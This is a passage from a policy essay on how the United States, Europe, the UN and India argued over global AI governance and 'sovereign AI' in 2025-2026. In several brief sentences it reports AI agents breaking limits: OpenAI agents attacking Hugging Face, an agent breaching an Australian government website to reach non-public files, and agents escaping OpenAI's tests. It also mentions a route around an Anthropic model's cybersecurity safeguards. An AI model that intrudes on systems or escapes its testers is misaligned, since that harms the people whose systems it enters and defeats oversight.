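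Vance also left room for international rules, asking for international regulatory regimes that would foster AI instead of strangling it. His complaint was about what the rules contain, not who makes them. A government with that position could sign an AI treaty that it considered good for innovation. Nineteen months later, Trump's language at the General Assembly left much less room for such a treaty.

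### The statement that Washington and London declined

About 60 countries and organisations, including China, India and the EU, endorsed the summit's statement on "inclusive and sustainable" AI. They agreed to widen access to AI, to make it open, transparent, ethical, safe and trustworthy, and to encourage innovation while avoiding market concentration. They also wanted AI to benefit workers and the environment, and called for better-coordinated international governance. The practical commitments were modest, such as a platform for public-interest AI and a network of institutions to study AI's effects on work. The statement set no threshold of danger and created no regulator, and signing it would have placed almost no legal obligations on the United States.

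The American delegation gave no separate reason on the day for refusing to sign, so Vance's speech is the best guide. Another clue is a September 2025 speech in which Kratsios, the White House science adviser, listed "social equity, climate catastrophism and so-called existential risk" as ideological fixations that endanger progress. The first two are close to what "inclusive" and "sustainable" mean in the Paris title, and the administration was fighting both ideas in domestic policy at the time. It probably disliked the content of the statement at least as much as the idea of an international text.

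Britain refused to sign the Paris declaration for different reasons. A government spokesperson said that London agreed with much of the text but felt it lacked practical clarity on global governance and did not deal sufficiently with harder questions of national security. Vance, by contrast, thought governments were already too worried about danger and governance. Britain also signed separate summit agreements on cybersecurity and on sustainability, one of the subjects Washington disliked. Downing Street denied that it was following the Americans. Critics doubted this, because Britain was trying to stay on good terms with Trump, but its later conduct fits the stated reasons fairly well. Within days it renamed its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute, and a year later it did not join the American vote against the UN's Scientific Panel.

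### Kratsios at the Security Council in 2025

Sovereignty became a main theme when the argument moved to the UN. On 24 September 2025, South Korea's president, Lee Jae-myung, chaired an open debate on AI at the Security Council, in which states outside the Council could ask to speak. The transcript in the United Nations' *Artificial intelligence and international peace and security* (2025) records Kratsios saying that the United States totally rejected "all efforts by international bodies to assert centralized control" and global governance of AI.

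One reason he gave was that the way to a good future lay in the freedom of citizens, the cooperation of statesmen and "the independence and sovereignty of nations", not in "bureaucratic management". He also argued that broad over-regulation encourages centralisation, which raises the danger that someone will use AI "for tyranny and conquest". His phrase "so-called existential risk" shows that he did not accept the danger that a global limit would be meant to prevent.

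Kratsios also said the United States would help allies and trade partners build "their own sovereign AI ecosystems with secure American technology", through a programme to export complete packages of AI technology. The Telegraph India's *We reject global AI governance* reports that he repeated both the rejection and the offer in New Delhi in February 2026.

Russia was also sceptical that day, but only about the forum, whereas Kratsios rejected the whole idea of governing AI through international bodies. The Russian representative doubted that AI as a general topic fell within the Council's mandate and complained that Western states were overrepresented there. He also said that an AI race without matching safety efforts could pose an existential risk to humanity.

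### The vote on the Scientific Panel

The United States let the Assembly create the Scientific Panel in August 2025 without asking for a vote. It was willing to stand alone at that meeting, casting the only vote against a text on cooperation with the Commonwealth of Independent States, a group of former Soviet republics, according to the United Nations' *General Assembly Takes Action on Drafts on Security Council Equitable Representation*. By February 2026, when the Assembly had to appoint the Panel's 40 members, the United States had decided to oppose the Panel openly and requested a recorded vote.

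The General Assembly appointed the members of the artificial intelligence panel by 117 votes to 2, with the United States and Paraguay against and Tunisia and Ukraine abstaining, according to the United Nations' *General Assembly Appoints Artificial Intelligence Panel, Names Joint Inspection Unit Members*. American allies in Europe and Asia voted in favour, The Republic reports. There was very little open opposition, but the breadth of support is less certain because the other 72 member states did not vote.

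The American representative began by saying that, "with sovereignty in mind", the United States strongly objected to the Panel as constituted. She called the Panel and the Global Dialogue a "significant overreach of the UN's mandate and competence". She said the UN should return to its core missions of peace and security, human rights and humanitarian assistance, and not try to "regulate or stifle" technologies that will decide economic and strategic competition.

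The Panel may not prescribe policy, so the word "regulate" does not fit it. The objection makes more sense as a worry that the Panel's work will lead to rules, since governments often base negotiations on international scientific assessments. The reports of the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change, for example, contributed directly to the climate treaties. That worry is reasonable for a government that wants no such rules, but it is a stronger reason to oppose a proposed treaty than to oppose a literature review.

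Other delegations mostly regretted the vote. Uruguay's representative, speaking for the Group of 77 and China, a bloc of developing countries, repeated the bloc's demand for frameworks that guarantee those countries a fair part in shaping AI governance. Spain's representative said AI created an interdependence that required "governance frameworks that no State can build by itself". Ukraine abstained for a reason unrelated to the American argument: its representative supported the Panel but objected to the expert nominated by Russia, who he said managed a leading state-owned bank.

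*Why the US shows little interest in global AI governance* (2026), an opinion piece in the Chinese state newspaper Global Times, links the Paris refusal and the Panel vote. It argues that Washington prefers a small group of close allies in which it can keep setting the rules. The newspaper has an obvious interest in making this argument, but the American delegation did say it would work with like-minded nations, and the United States had by then begun Pax Silica, its own coalition on AI supply chains.

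### Geneva

The United States took part at working level in the first Global Dialogue in Geneva in July 2026, although it had called the Dialogue an overreach five months earlier. Katie Strickland, a senior adviser in Kratsios's office, spoke about adoption, economic growth and "liberty-preserving deployment", according to *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide* (Tanner, Kerry and colleagues, 2026). In the same session, Secretary-General António Guterres called for a global governance system for AI, and the EU's representative warned against a race to the bottom.

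Sending a junior delegation to a forum lets a government hear what others plan without lending the forum much prestige. It also fits the American claim to support dialogue. The Dialogue in Geneva did little to test that claim because nobody there was negotiating a binding text.

The consultations before the session give Washington some indirect support. Organisers received more than 1,500 written submissions. Tanner and colleagues report that governments were the only group to rank capacity building first, while most other groups put safety first. An American speech about adoption was therefore closer to what many governments wanted than the gap between Washington and the UN suggests. However, the organisers also complained that the countries most exposed to AI's consequences have had the least say in its rules, according to EIN Presswire's *UN Global Dialogue opens with urgent call for safe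 and inclusive AI* (2026). Strickland's themes do not address that complaint.

### Trump's speech of September 2026

Trump rejected a "globalist scheme" in his address to the General Assembly on 22 September 2026. *Trump threatens Iran, pushes ‘Super Intelligence’ and challenges UN in sweeping address* (Qazinform, 2026) reports that he also pledged to oppose global taxes, rejected the idea of a global government and said nations had a right to remain sovereign. He included AI among the matters that he did not want international bodies to decide.

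On AI itself, Trump talked about winning. "Whoever wins super intelligence, wins", he said, and promised to keep the American lead over China, according to the extract in RedState's *Trump* (2026). MeriTalk reports that he mocked warnings that AI could "kill us all". He cited sovereignty in telling the UN to stay out, but his reason for developing AI quickly was the one Vance had given in Paris.

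Trump also announced that American government documents would replace "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence", because "artificial" made the technology sound fake. Kratsios adopted the term a day later. Researchers normally use "superintelligence" for hypothetical systems that far outperform people at nearly everything. Trump uses it for all AI, so his rejection of international control covers ordinary chatbots as well as the most dangerous systems.

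Trump allowed for some restraint, saying "we have to be careful" and that the Department of Justice and other law enforcement bodies would "rein things in if we have to do that". A few sentences later he said the government would encourage the technology and not rein it in. Prosecutors mostly act under existing law after somebody has done harm, while licensing or a capability threshold applies before a company releases or even trains a system. Even as national policy, Trump's approach was therefore much looser than the limits other governments were discussing.

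### The Council meeting of 23 September 2026

France held the presidency of the Security Council that month and used it to call a ministerial briefing on frontier AI the next day, chaired by Foreign Minister Jean-Noël Barrot. In a briefing, which is narrower than the open debate of 2025, outside experts speak first and then the Council's 15 members respond. Because the Council's mandate is peace and security, France had to show that the subject belonged there. It argued that AI makes dangerous expertise in cyber, biology and chemistry easier to obtain, the Center on International Cooperation reports.

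Four people briefed the Council: Yoshua Bengio, the Canadian computer scientist who co-chairs the UN's Scientific Panel; Sam Altman, chief executive of OpenAI; Dario Amodei, chief executive of Anthropic; and Clément Delangue, co-founder of Hugging Face. Bengio was due to speak first, and Amodei and Delangue were to appear remotely, according to The Brussels Times' *AI executives to address UN Security Council on Wednesday* (2026). All three companies are based in the United States.

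Bengio named catastrophic misuse, concentration of power and loss of control as the main threats. He asked for a common definition of AI incidents, a shared system for reporting them, and international agreements to promote AI that is safe by design, according to Xinhua's *UN meeting calls for stronger governance, global cooperation on frontier AI* (2026). *UN Security Council hears AI lab chiefs on loss-of-control risk* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that he also called for licensing of frontier AI.

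Altman said companies should not build systems without strong evidence that people can keep them safe, and asked for common international standards for measuring capabilities and risks. Amodei wanted to start with narrow agreements that every country could support, such as a ban on using AI to develop biological weapons. He also proposed evaluation and verification systems that would let states assess frontier models and, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *AI chiefs press UN for global safety rules* (2026), international reporting of serious incidents. These proposals would not create a world regulator, but verification between states would need some shared system.

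OpenAI's agents had attacked Delangue's company in July. The Indian Express' *AI leaders warn UN of security risks as systems grow more powerful* reports that he told the Council the company had defended itself with a Chinese model because that model had fewer restrictions than comparable American tools. Asharq Al-Awsat's *عمالقة الذكاء الاصطناعي يحذّرون من «أخطار وجودية»* (2026) reports that he considered unequal access to strong AI the greatest danger, both between attackers and defenders and between powerful states and the rest. His argument is closer to a claim for access than to a call for limits.

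Kratsios then rejected nearly all of it on behalf of the United States, where these companies work. He said international dialogue "cannot be allowed to drift towards global governance" and that American measures to keep frontier AI safe meant there was no reason to pause development or "constrain it with new global governance structures", A News reports. The measures he listed were tests of new models with the frontier laboratories, clearinghouses to coordinate fixes for software vulnerabilities, and clearer guidance on existing criminal law, according to MeriTalk.

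The European members of the Council disagreed. Barrot compared AI to the early atomic age and said the international community had to regulate it now, as it had the atom. Britain's foreign secretary, Ed Miliband, said technology leaders were right to tell governments plainly that preventing disaster could not be left to them alone, Asharq Al-Awsat reports. He promised to put AI at the centre of Britain's G20 presidency in 2027.

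### The case for refusing, and the replies

American officials have mostly stated their case in short speeches, so parts of it have to be inferred. Their most serious argument is about accountability. Rules on AI will affect how people work, speak and defend themselves, so people should be able to remove those who make them. Americans can vote out a member of Congress but not an official of an international regulator. Kratsios summarized this by saying that Americans' representatives would regulate for Americans.

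The Senate's role in ratifying treaties partly addresses the American objection, because the United States could join an AI treaty only if two-thirds of its elected senators consented. This requirement works well for a fixed rule, such as a ban on AI-designed biological weapons. It works less well for a body that could later tighten its own rules without returning to the Senate, so the objection is still strong in that case.

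The argument also leaves out everyone who cannot vote in American elections. On the day of the Council meeting, Australian Prime Minister Anthony Albanese disclosed that an OpenAI agent had got into an Australian government website in June and reached non-public files, The Indian Express reports. Australia's parliament can regulate what companies sell in Australia but not how a company in San Francisco tests its agents, and Australians cannot vote for the US Congress, which can. The breach is an example of what Bengio described when he told the Council that the threat "does not respect the borders we defend", according to The Korea Times' *AI leaders warn UN of security risks as systems grow more powerful* (2026).

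Accountability to voters is also a weaker argument against a global regulator if the voters' representatives do not intend to regulate. Trump has argued that the country needs no new AI-specific rules. His June 2026 executive order set up a voluntary arrangement in which developers give the government access to a frontier model for up to 30 days before release. Tanner and colleagues note that the order expressly disclaims mandatory licensing. In December 2025 Trump had ordered the Justice Department to create a task force to challenge state AI laws in court, although state legislators also represent Americans.

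A second worry is that rivals would capture any global body. Vance warned allies in Paris about authoritarian governments, and Kratsios argued in 2025 that centralisation invites tyranny. The wide support for China's own AI resolution gives this worry some basis, and Ukraine's complaint about the Russian expert is a concrete example.

But the safeguards are fairly strong. Washington can veto Security Council resolutions and refuse to join any treaty, and the Scientific Panel's rules cap the number of members from each country. Ukraine, which objected to one expert, abstained and named that expert, but also joined a European statement that welcomed the Panel. Staying away can also help rivals, since an absent government cannot influence who is hired or how rules are drafted.

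At the 2025 debate, Pakistan's defence minister, Khawaja Muhammad Asif, raised the opposite fear of domination. He said AI must not become "a tool of coercion or technological monopoly" and wanted its governance anchored in the UN. Panama's foreign minister asked for independent auditing of AI systems and said private developers could not go on escaping public scrutiny. Sierra Leone's foreign minister wanted a global framework to limit the harm from a few countries and companies having such power over everyone else. These governments believe that a few countries and companies already dominate AI. They have a point, since the Scientific Panel's first report found, according to Tanner and colleagues, that the United States had about 75% of the computing power in the world's 500 largest AI supercomputers and China about 15%. The same figures help explain the American position, because an equal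 cap on every country would constrain the United States most.

Bengio also used the word sovereignty against the American view in 2025, warning states not to "cede our collective human and national sovereignty" to companies or the models they deploy. A government that cannot inspect or restrain a foreign company's systems has lost some control of its territory, even if no UN official has interfered. On this view, international rules could protect sovereignty. Kratsios treated international bodies as the main threat to it and hardly discussed the companies.

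Another objection to global rules is that international bodies are slow and AI changes quickly, so a rule may be out of date before it takes effect and still hold back useful work. Guterres replied in 2025 that governments had managed dangerous technologies before, "from nuclear arms control to aviation safety", by agreeing rules and building institutions. Aviation supports his point, since international standards have not stopped airlines from growing. It is a weaker guide to when to regulate, because aviation regulators could learn from crashes that killed hundreds of people rather than millions.

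The UN's own AI bodies are too weak to justify the American complaint. They have not stifled anything, though critics could fairly call them irrelevant.

Kratsios's fourth argument, made to the Council in 2026, was that "you cannot govern technology you do not understand," and he wanted the Council to help countries build domestic capacity, The Indian Express reports. This is sensible as far as it goes, since a regulator without good engineers will either miss dangers or forbid harmless things. But most states have no frontier laboratory and few people who can test a frontier model, so they will need years to build national expertise. The Scientific Panel exists to share this kind of knowledge, and the United States voted against appointing its members. Amodei, who heads a leading American laboratory, said no company and no nation could manage the risks alone, which suggests that even the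 country with the most expertise does not have enough.

Much of the disagreement depends on how dangerous AI is, which appeals to sovereignty cannot settle. If the danger is small, a global limit has drawbacks and little benefit, and Kratsios is right to refuse one no matter who would run it. If an AI failure in one country could kill people in every other, a government that values its independence has a strong reason to want limits on the others. In 2025 Kratsios referred to "so-called" existential risk. In 2026 he said the frontier could move "safely and responsibly" under American measures, a claim that can at least be checked. Agents had escaped from OpenAI's tests that summer, which is evidence against it.

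### What Washington still accepts

Kratsios told the Council that the United States supports international dialogue on emerging technology, as long as it does not turn into governance. He said the Council and similar bodies should share best practices. This could cover much useful work, such as methods for testing models or securing them against theft, while leaving each government free to ignore what it learns.

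The administration also accepts joint commitments made in small groups to address particular harms. At their summit in Évian in June 2026, the leaders of the G7 countries, including the United States, adopted a declaration on protecting minors online that includes coordinated action against AI-generated child sexual abuse material, according to Tanner and colleagues. The summit's texts left out the Hiroshima AI Process, the G7's voluntary code for developers of advanced AI. While the Council met in New York, American and Chinese officials were discussing a system for notifying each other of serious AI incidents, The Korea Times reports.

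On 23 September 2025, the day before Kratsios rejected global governance of AI, Trump told the General Assembly that the United States would lead an international effort to enforce the Biological Weapons Convention with an AI verification system that everyone could trust. He said he hoped the UN would play a constructive role. The Convention, in force since 1975, bans developing, producing and stockpiling biological weapons, but it has no inspectors. Negotiators spent more than six years on a protocol to add them. The United States rejected the draft in 2001, arguing that inspections would not catch cheats and would expose American defence and commercial secrets.

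This proposal is consistent with Washington's refusal to accept limits on AI, because it would use AI to help enforce a limit on weapons. It would still require the United States to trust an international system with a sensitive question. Trump did not explain how it would work. Presumably software would search scientific papers, equipment sales, satellite images and similar data for signs of a weapons programme, and flag suspicious laboratories.

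Inspectors would still have to visit the flagged laboratories to find out which ones were working on weapons. If there were 10,000 relevant laboratories in the world, five of them working on weapons, and the system detected 80% of the illegal ones and wrongly flagged 1% of the others, it would flag four illegal laboratories and about 100 lawful ones. Only about 4% of its alarms would be correct. The inspections would have to include any flagged laboratories in the United States, which refused that kind of inspection in 2001.

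## How Washington redefined AI sovereignty in 2026

A government without its own chips or models gains little when the United States rejects global rules. In 2026 the Trump administration therefore developed the offer of "sovereign" AI on American technology that Kratsios had made at the Security Council in September 2025. Lawfare, an American publication on law and national security, quotes him telling Congress that American companies would sell it as "modular AI stack packages". The stack is the set of layers an AI service depends on, from chips and data centres to models and applications. At an APEC meeting in August 2025, his office had listed AI sovereignty, data privacy and technical customisation as things buyers could expect from American exports.

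Consensus Drift's *What I Heard in Delhi About Sovereign AI* counts about 130 sovereign AI projects in more than 50 countries, up from about 50 projects in 30 countries in 2024. It finds that many of them aim to reduce reliance on foreign technology, including American technology. The administration therefore had to appeal to governments that were partly trying to rely less on the United States.

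### Kratsios in New Delhi

In February 2026, Kratsios led the American delegation to the AI Impact Summit in New Delhi, the successor to the Paris summit. In *Remarks by Director Michael Kratsios at the India AI Impact Summit* (2026), he defined "real AI sovereignty" as "owning and using best-in-class technology for the benefit of your people" while charting a national destiny. He called complete self-containment "unrealistic for any country". He said governments should buy the best components now while letting their own companies develop alternatives.

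This definition still requires ownership but no longer requires domestic production. That is a fairly ordinary idea of sovereignty, since most air forces fly foreign aircraft and their countries are still considered independent. But those air forces depend on the manufacturers for spare parts and software, and countries that buy foreign AI have the same problem.

Kratsios linked the definition to the refusal, arguing that AI governance has to serve the needs of particular people and so "must be local". He described international efforts as "either purely symbolic or a sacrifice of national self-determination". The United States nevertheless signed the summit's non-binding declaration, alongside China and Russia, MeriTalk reports.

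Washington makes this offer mainly through the American AI Exports Program, which Trump ordered in July 2025. Groups of companies propose complete packages of chips, data centres, models, security and applications for particular countries, and the government picks some for diplomatic and financial support. Kratsios said poorer countries face two extra obstacles, money and technical skill. He announced new AI programmes at several American lending and aid agencies, a World Bank fund, and a branch of the Peace Corps to help countries put the technology to use. A National Champions Initiative would bring partner countries' companies into the American packages.

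He also reminded India that Trump had repealed the Biden administration's "diffusion framework", a January 2025 rule that would have capped how many advanced chips most countries could import. The repeal addressed a real complaint about access but left older licence requirements in place, including the October 2023 requirements for more than 40 countries.

"They build it; it's yours", Kratsios said of American infrastructure. A health ministry that bought a package for its hospitals would own the building and the servers, and encryption could keep patients' records inside the country and unreadable to the contractor. If it used an open model, which anyone may download, it could keep running its copy whatever Washington decided. It would have much less control over future supplies, because replacement chips may need an American export licence, a closed model runs on its developer's terms,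 and Trump's order requires every package to comply with American export controls.

### Helberg's "innovation sovereignty"

Jacob Helberg, the under secretary of state who designed Pax Silica, attacked the rival meaning of AI sovereignty on 23 June 2026 in *The Digital Sovereignty Trap*, an essay in the State Department's newsletter. He accused the UN of wanting every country to own an "irreducible minimum" of AI, including computers, data and models.

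Helberg argued that if forty governments each paid for a national AI company that did the same thing, most of the companies would be selling in markets too small to support even one, and competition would push their margins towards zero. By the time they had copied last year's technology, American firms would have moved on. A company that invented something new would have no competitors and would keep the profits. He therefore proposed "innovation sovereignty", which he defined as "the power not to copy what exists, but to create what does not".

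His example was 5G mobile networks. The United States had no large domestic maker of the radio equipment, so it bought from allies, while American companies built the cloud services and software that run over the networks.

The economics are sound for commercial products, but he overstates the position he is attacking. An irreducible minimum is much less than a complete stack. Helberg says the proposed UN fund would be worth several billion dollars. Even $10 billion would be under 2% of the nearly $700 billion that, according to Kratsios, the four largest American AI companies planned to spend in 2026. Few people in New Delhi were asking for full duplication. Brookings' *Takeaways from the India AI Impact Summit* found many panellists aware of the barriers of scale and more interested in specific national needs, such as local languages. A government may also want a modest model for its courts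 or army even if the model never makes money.

The 5G example supports Helberg only up to a point. American operators could buy from Ericsson in Sweden, Nokia in Finland or Samsung in South Korea, so no single government could cut them off. A country buying the best AI chips chooses mainly among American designers, all subject to the same export rules. Washington has not always followed his advice. Under the CHIPS Act of 2022 it set aside $39 billion in grants for domestic chip manufacturing, although Taiwan already made the most advanced chips, and in August 2025 the Trump administration took a stake of about 10% in Intel. Helberg himself said in February 2026 that industrial capacity "is sovereignty", according to New India Abroad's *US pushes Pax Silica in AI era pivot*.

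Kratsios and Helberg define sovereignty slightly differently. Under Kratsios's definition, a country that buys a good American package and runs it well is sovereign, but Helberg's definition also requires it to invent something. Helberg narrows the gap by saying that each country keeps a "learning loop", the knowledge its firms and institutions gain from using the technology. Decode39's *America’s new tech doctrine is built around trusted allies* describes the result as "trusted interdependence", in which each ally specialises. Specialising is more attractive for a country that makes chip equipment than for one that supplies ore.

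### Pax Silica and the Joint Statement

Seven countries signed the Pax Silica Declaration in Washington on 12 December 2025: the United States, Britain, Japan, South Korea, Singapore, Australia and Israel. The text, published by Australia's Department of Industry as *The Pax Silica Declaration by countries attending the Pax Silica Summit* (2025), covers the whole supply chain, including minerals, energy, chips and "frontier foundation models". For this technology, the signatories undertake to "endeavor to provide access to trusted partners". They also want to reduce "excessive dependencies" and to cooperate in enforcing their own policies on sensitive technologies. The declaration therefore provides for both access and restriction, and a partner that loses its trusted status can lose access.

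By August 2026 the Declaration had 25 signatories, according to *Tracking Pax Silica’s Evolution* (2026), a timeline by the Washington think tank ITIF. Helberg told the Financial Times that the group would shape an American alternative to initiatives such as the UN's Global Digital Compact, according to Brussels Report's *EU joins US-led Pax Silica initiative* (2026).

At the second Pax Silica summit, on 25 June 2026, 35 governments signed a separate *Joint Statement on AI Opportunity Partnership*. In the text published by Japan's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, two sentences cover regulation. The signatories support "policies and frameworks that advance technological innovation and promote investment" and "aim to champion a pro-growth regulatory environment" that lets businesses and citizens in all their economies "test, deploy, and scale secure and trusted AI ecosystems". The rest concerns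 research, minerals, energy, investment and joint exports of AI technology.

The State Department published the full list of signatories the next day, according to MLex's *US publishes list of nations signing Pax Silica AI declaration* (2026). They include Japan, Italy, Estonia, Qatar, the United Arab Emirates and Bahrain. Bahrain signed although it was not yet a member of Pax Silica, according to Middle East AI News' *Bahrain, Qatar and UAE sign Pax Silica Summit joint statement* (2026), and Estonia became only an observer, according to Estonia's Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *Foreign Minister Tsahkna* (2026).

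Helberg told the summit that governments should not approach AI "primarily through the lens of restriction", according to The National's *US expands Pax Silica consortium's AI footprint* (2026). Japan's Ministry of Foreign Affairs described the summit in more restrained terms, as 35 governments "affirming their shared understanding" about innovation and cooperation.

Neither the Declaration nor the Joint Statement contains the word "sovereignty", which American officials had used only in speeches and essays. The word first appeared in the coalition's texts on 15 November 2026, when ten members, including India, Qatar and the United Arab Emirates, signed the San Francisco Declaration. Its opening line, reproduced in Tulsa Today's *Secure Foundations* (2026), refers to a shared interest in "the sovereignty, security, and prosperity of our peoples". The ten adopted Trump's term "super intelligence",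 with a footnote explaining that for some participants it means artificial intelligence. They also agreed to set up working groups. The proposed groups include one on pro-innovation policy and one on security and resilience.

### If governments propose a global risk limit

If a group of governments proposed a treaty in 2027 capping the computing power used to train any model, the Joint Statement would not legally prevent Japan from joining. The signatories "support", "aim", "plan" and "seek", which are verbs that diplomats choose when they do not want to create legal obligations.

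Japan's signature would still be politically awkward, more so for some kinds of limit than others. A ban on using AI to design biological weapons fits the statement easily, because no signatory is trying to attract investment in that. A capability threshold with compulsory tests is arguable, since Japan could say that tests make AI "secure and trusted" and Washington could say that they slow down builders and startups. A cap on computing power or the pace of development is the hardest to reconcile with letting developers "scale", and Japan would have to argue that a catastrophe would damage growth more than the cap.

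The Joint Statement also does not say who should make rules. It does not mention the UN, treaties or global governance, so no signatory endorsed the American non-interference claim by signing it. The signatories also did not promise to relax their own laws. Italy and Estonia signed and still had to apply the EU's extra duties for developers of the largest models.

American pressure could matter more than the wording. In August 2026 Reuters described a draft State Department letter to the 35 signatories, and Outlook Business' *China Or US?* relays its contents. The drafters called signing the Pax Silica Declaration "not merely a membership subscription, but a commitment", although some of the intended recipients had never signed it. They also ruled out membership of "duplicative initiatives whose expectations conflict with our own", evidently meaning WAICO, China's new AI organisation. Outlook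 India's *US To Tell Partners To Pick Sides In AI Race With China* identifies Kazakhstan as the only country known to have joined both groups. The department would not comment on the leak, and Reuters could not establish when it would send the letter.

A treaty limiting AI risk would not duplicate Pax Silica, which has no such limit. But officials willing to write that letter might well treat a treaty run by the UN, or backed by Beijing, as a conflicting initiative. The letter is also hard to reconcile with Kratsios's promise of policies "under your control", because most governments consider choosing suppliers and partners part of control. A month earlier, China's ambassador in Geneva had defined digital sovereignty as freedom from being forced to take sides.

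Pax Silica would make a cap on computing easier to enforce if Washington ever wanted one. Its members include the Netherlands, Japan and South Korea, which supply much of the world's chipmaking equipment and memory. Middle East AI News reports that G42, an Abu Dhabi company, has proposed that partners continuously track the location and authorised use of American chips. Inspectors would need similar tracking to check compliance with a cap.

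### Dependence on American decisions

Thirteen days before the June summit, the Commerce Department used export controls to bar Anthropic from giving foreigners access to its newest models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5 (Kahn, *Anthropic disables Fable and Mythos AI models*, 2026). The order covered every foreign national, inside or outside the United States, including citizens of Japan and Britain, two of Pax Silica's founding members. Anthropic switched both models off for all customers to make sure it complied (Bloomberg Government, *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order*, 2026).

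The concern was a possible way around the safeguards that limited Fable 5's use for some cybersecurity tasks, such as finding software vulnerabilities. Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* adds that Anthropic considered the problem narrow and said it had not received detailed written support for the government's position. Anthropic's older models stayed available, but a foreign ministry that had built a service on Fable 5 would have had to rebuild it.

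A State Department representative told The National that American dominance and the protection of critical technologies "are not mutually exclusive". Helberg said the careful handling of advanced models was meant to protect friends and partners from attack. The order may have protected them, but the Declaration gave them no part in making the order. The order also shows that American officials accept stopping a frontier model because of its capabilities, provided they make the decision.

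European officials had been working on the same weakness. On 25 June the Commission signed the Pax Silica Declaration for the EU, according to the European Commission's *Commission signs Pax Silica declaration* (2026). Earlier that month it had proposed a Cloud and AI Development Act, which would grade AI and cloud systems on four levels of sovereignty and security. The act aims to ensure that no supplier holds a "kill switch" over sensitive public services, according to the German Marshall Fund's *Europe Tackles Tech Sovereignty*. In the Philippines the worry was about territory. In July Helberg had to answer suggestions that a planned Pax Silica industrial hub could erode Manila's jurisdiction, according to Seth's *Philippines, sovereignty, Pax Silica Industrial Hub* (2026).

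American officials reply that full self-sufficiency in AI is out of reach, and Kratsios and Helberg are right about that. Even the United States depends on Taiwan to make its best chips and on the Netherlands for the machines that print them. Most countries would lose years of useful AI in hospitals and schools if they waited for a complete domestic stack. Switching to China would not remove the risk of losing access either, since Outlook Business reports that Beijing has been considering limits on foreign access to some of its advanced models.

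Most critics, however, ask for less than self-sufficiency. A government can keep a second supplier, run open models on machines it owns, or share a data centre with its neighbours. The Pax Silica Declaration itself uses the phrase "excessive dependencies", which a partner could reasonably apply to the United States as well as to China.

The texts are also loosely worded and non-binding, which leaves partners free to regulate and Washington free to withdraw a licence. A binding supply agreement could have required notice before a cut-off or compensation after one, but the partners have only a promise to "endeavor". In *The Purpose and Promise of Pax Silica*, Bean lists the complaints that the coalition is non-binding, unfocused and too centred on the United States, but still considers it the best-placed grouping of its kind.

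## India's claim that each nation may build its own models

India signed the Pax Silica Declaration in February 2026. Seven months later, Jaishankar told the UN General Assembly that each nation's right to shape its AI ecosystem covered "the development of its own models, and deployment strategies, consistent with its national goals", according to NDTV. He then promised that AI would be part of India's partnerships with the Global South, the developing countries India often claims to speak for.

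Jaishankar spent a few lines of the speech on AI and most of it on war, terrorism and shortages. His main theme was "a weaponisation of everything", meaning that governments were using finance, market access, supply chains and technology as leverage, according to Hindustan Times' *World on edge of abyss today, seeing weaponisation of everything*. He also said that "market denial" undermined the Global South's right to industrialise. Earlier that week he had urged developing countries not to "accept or legitimise" chokepoints in supply chains, according to The New Indian Express' *Global South in front row of global crisis, back row of decision-making* (2026).

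In that setting, the sentence on AI seems mainly to be a complaint about governments that control supplies. Unlike Trump, Jaishankar did not warn international regulators to stay away. The harm from AI that he named was misuse that sharpens bias and weakens mutual respect, which is very different from the catastrophes that the Security Council had discussed three days before. India could not speak at that meeting because it was not a Council member (it is campaigning for a seat in 2028–29).

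Jaishankar attached one condition to the right to build AI models, that a nation's models should suit its own goals, which each nation sets for itself. Taken literally, this would put any global risk limit below national policy, though a government can count avoiding a disaster among its goals. Because he was giving a short speech rather than drafting a treaty, India's earlier statements and its spending are better evidence of what it wants.

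### From a global framework to national models

In 2023 India asked for more international control than it does now. That December it hosted a meeting of the Global Partnership on AI, a group of 28 countries and the EU that did not include China. Prime Minister Narendra Modi said there that the world needed a global framework for the ethical use of AI, with protocols for testing and deploying high-risk and frontier tools. His proposal is probably the closest an Indian leader has come to calling for a global risk limit, although he did not say who would run the tests or what would happen to a model that failed.

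The declaration members adopted in New Delhi did not take up the protocols. Members committed to trustworthy AI rooted in democratic values and human rights, and listed risks such as disinformation, unemployment and threats to personal data. India's priorities are easier to see in the passages on fair access to computing and data, bringing in more low- and middle-income countries, and AI for farming.

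Domestic policy moved towards building AI models. On 1 March 2024 the technology ministry told large platforms to get the government's permission before releasing AI models that were unreliable or not fully tested. Start-ups and investors protested, and two weeks later the ministry dropped the requirement. On 7 March the cabinet approved the IndiaAI Mission, a five-year programme worth about ₹10,372 crore, or $1.25 billion. The largest part of the budget pays for computing power, which the government rents from private data centres and offers to researchers and start-ups at a subsidised price. By late 2025 the pool had more than 38,000 chips.

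Competition from China partly explains the timing of India's push for national models. In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek released a model that came close to the best American ones at a much lower reported cost. Within days India's technology minister, Ashwini Vaishnaw, invited proposals for Indian foundation models, the large general-purpose systems on which other applications run. Two weeks later Modi, who co-chaired the Paris summit, announced there that India was building a language model suited to its own diversity. He called for collective work on governance and standards to address risks, and said governance also had to promote innovation and reach the Global South. India signed the summit's statement, which Vance's delegation refused to sign.

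In April 2025 the government picked Sarvam AI, a Bengaluru start-up, to build the first of these models, and by the end of the year it had chosen twelve teams. Sarvam got the use of 4,096 Nvidia H100 chips for six months. If each chip continuously performed about 4 × 10^14 useful operations a second, the allocation would total roughly 2.6 × 10^25 operations (4,096 × 4 × 10^14 × 1.6 × 10^7 seconds), which is above the 10^25 threshold at which EU law presumes systemic risk. But no developer uses a whole allocation on one training run, because experiments and smaller models take up much of it. At the New Delhi summit in February 2026, Sarvam presented two models it had trained from scratch. The larger has 105 billion parameters, which makes it mid-sized by current standards.

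A worldwide cap at 10^25 operations could restrict India's national programme, but a cap at 10^27 would not. Even 38,000 chips as good as the H100, working on a single model for a whole year, would perform only about half that many operations, and many chips in the pool are weaker. The Mission's entire budget is also less than 0.2% of what the four largest American AI companies planned to spend in 2026 alone. For some years, then, India could accept quite a strict limit on the frontier without giving up anything it is doing now.

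Sarvam's models, though built in India, depend on American-designed chips that fall under American export rules. India's first large chip factory, which Tata is building in Gujarat, will make much older types than those that train AI. The Biden administration's diffusion framework would have limited India to the equivalent of about 50,000 H100 chips through 2027, apart from special licences for particular companies. The IndiaAI pool alone is nearly that large. Trump repealed the framework, but Indian officials had seen that Washington could easily impose such a cap.

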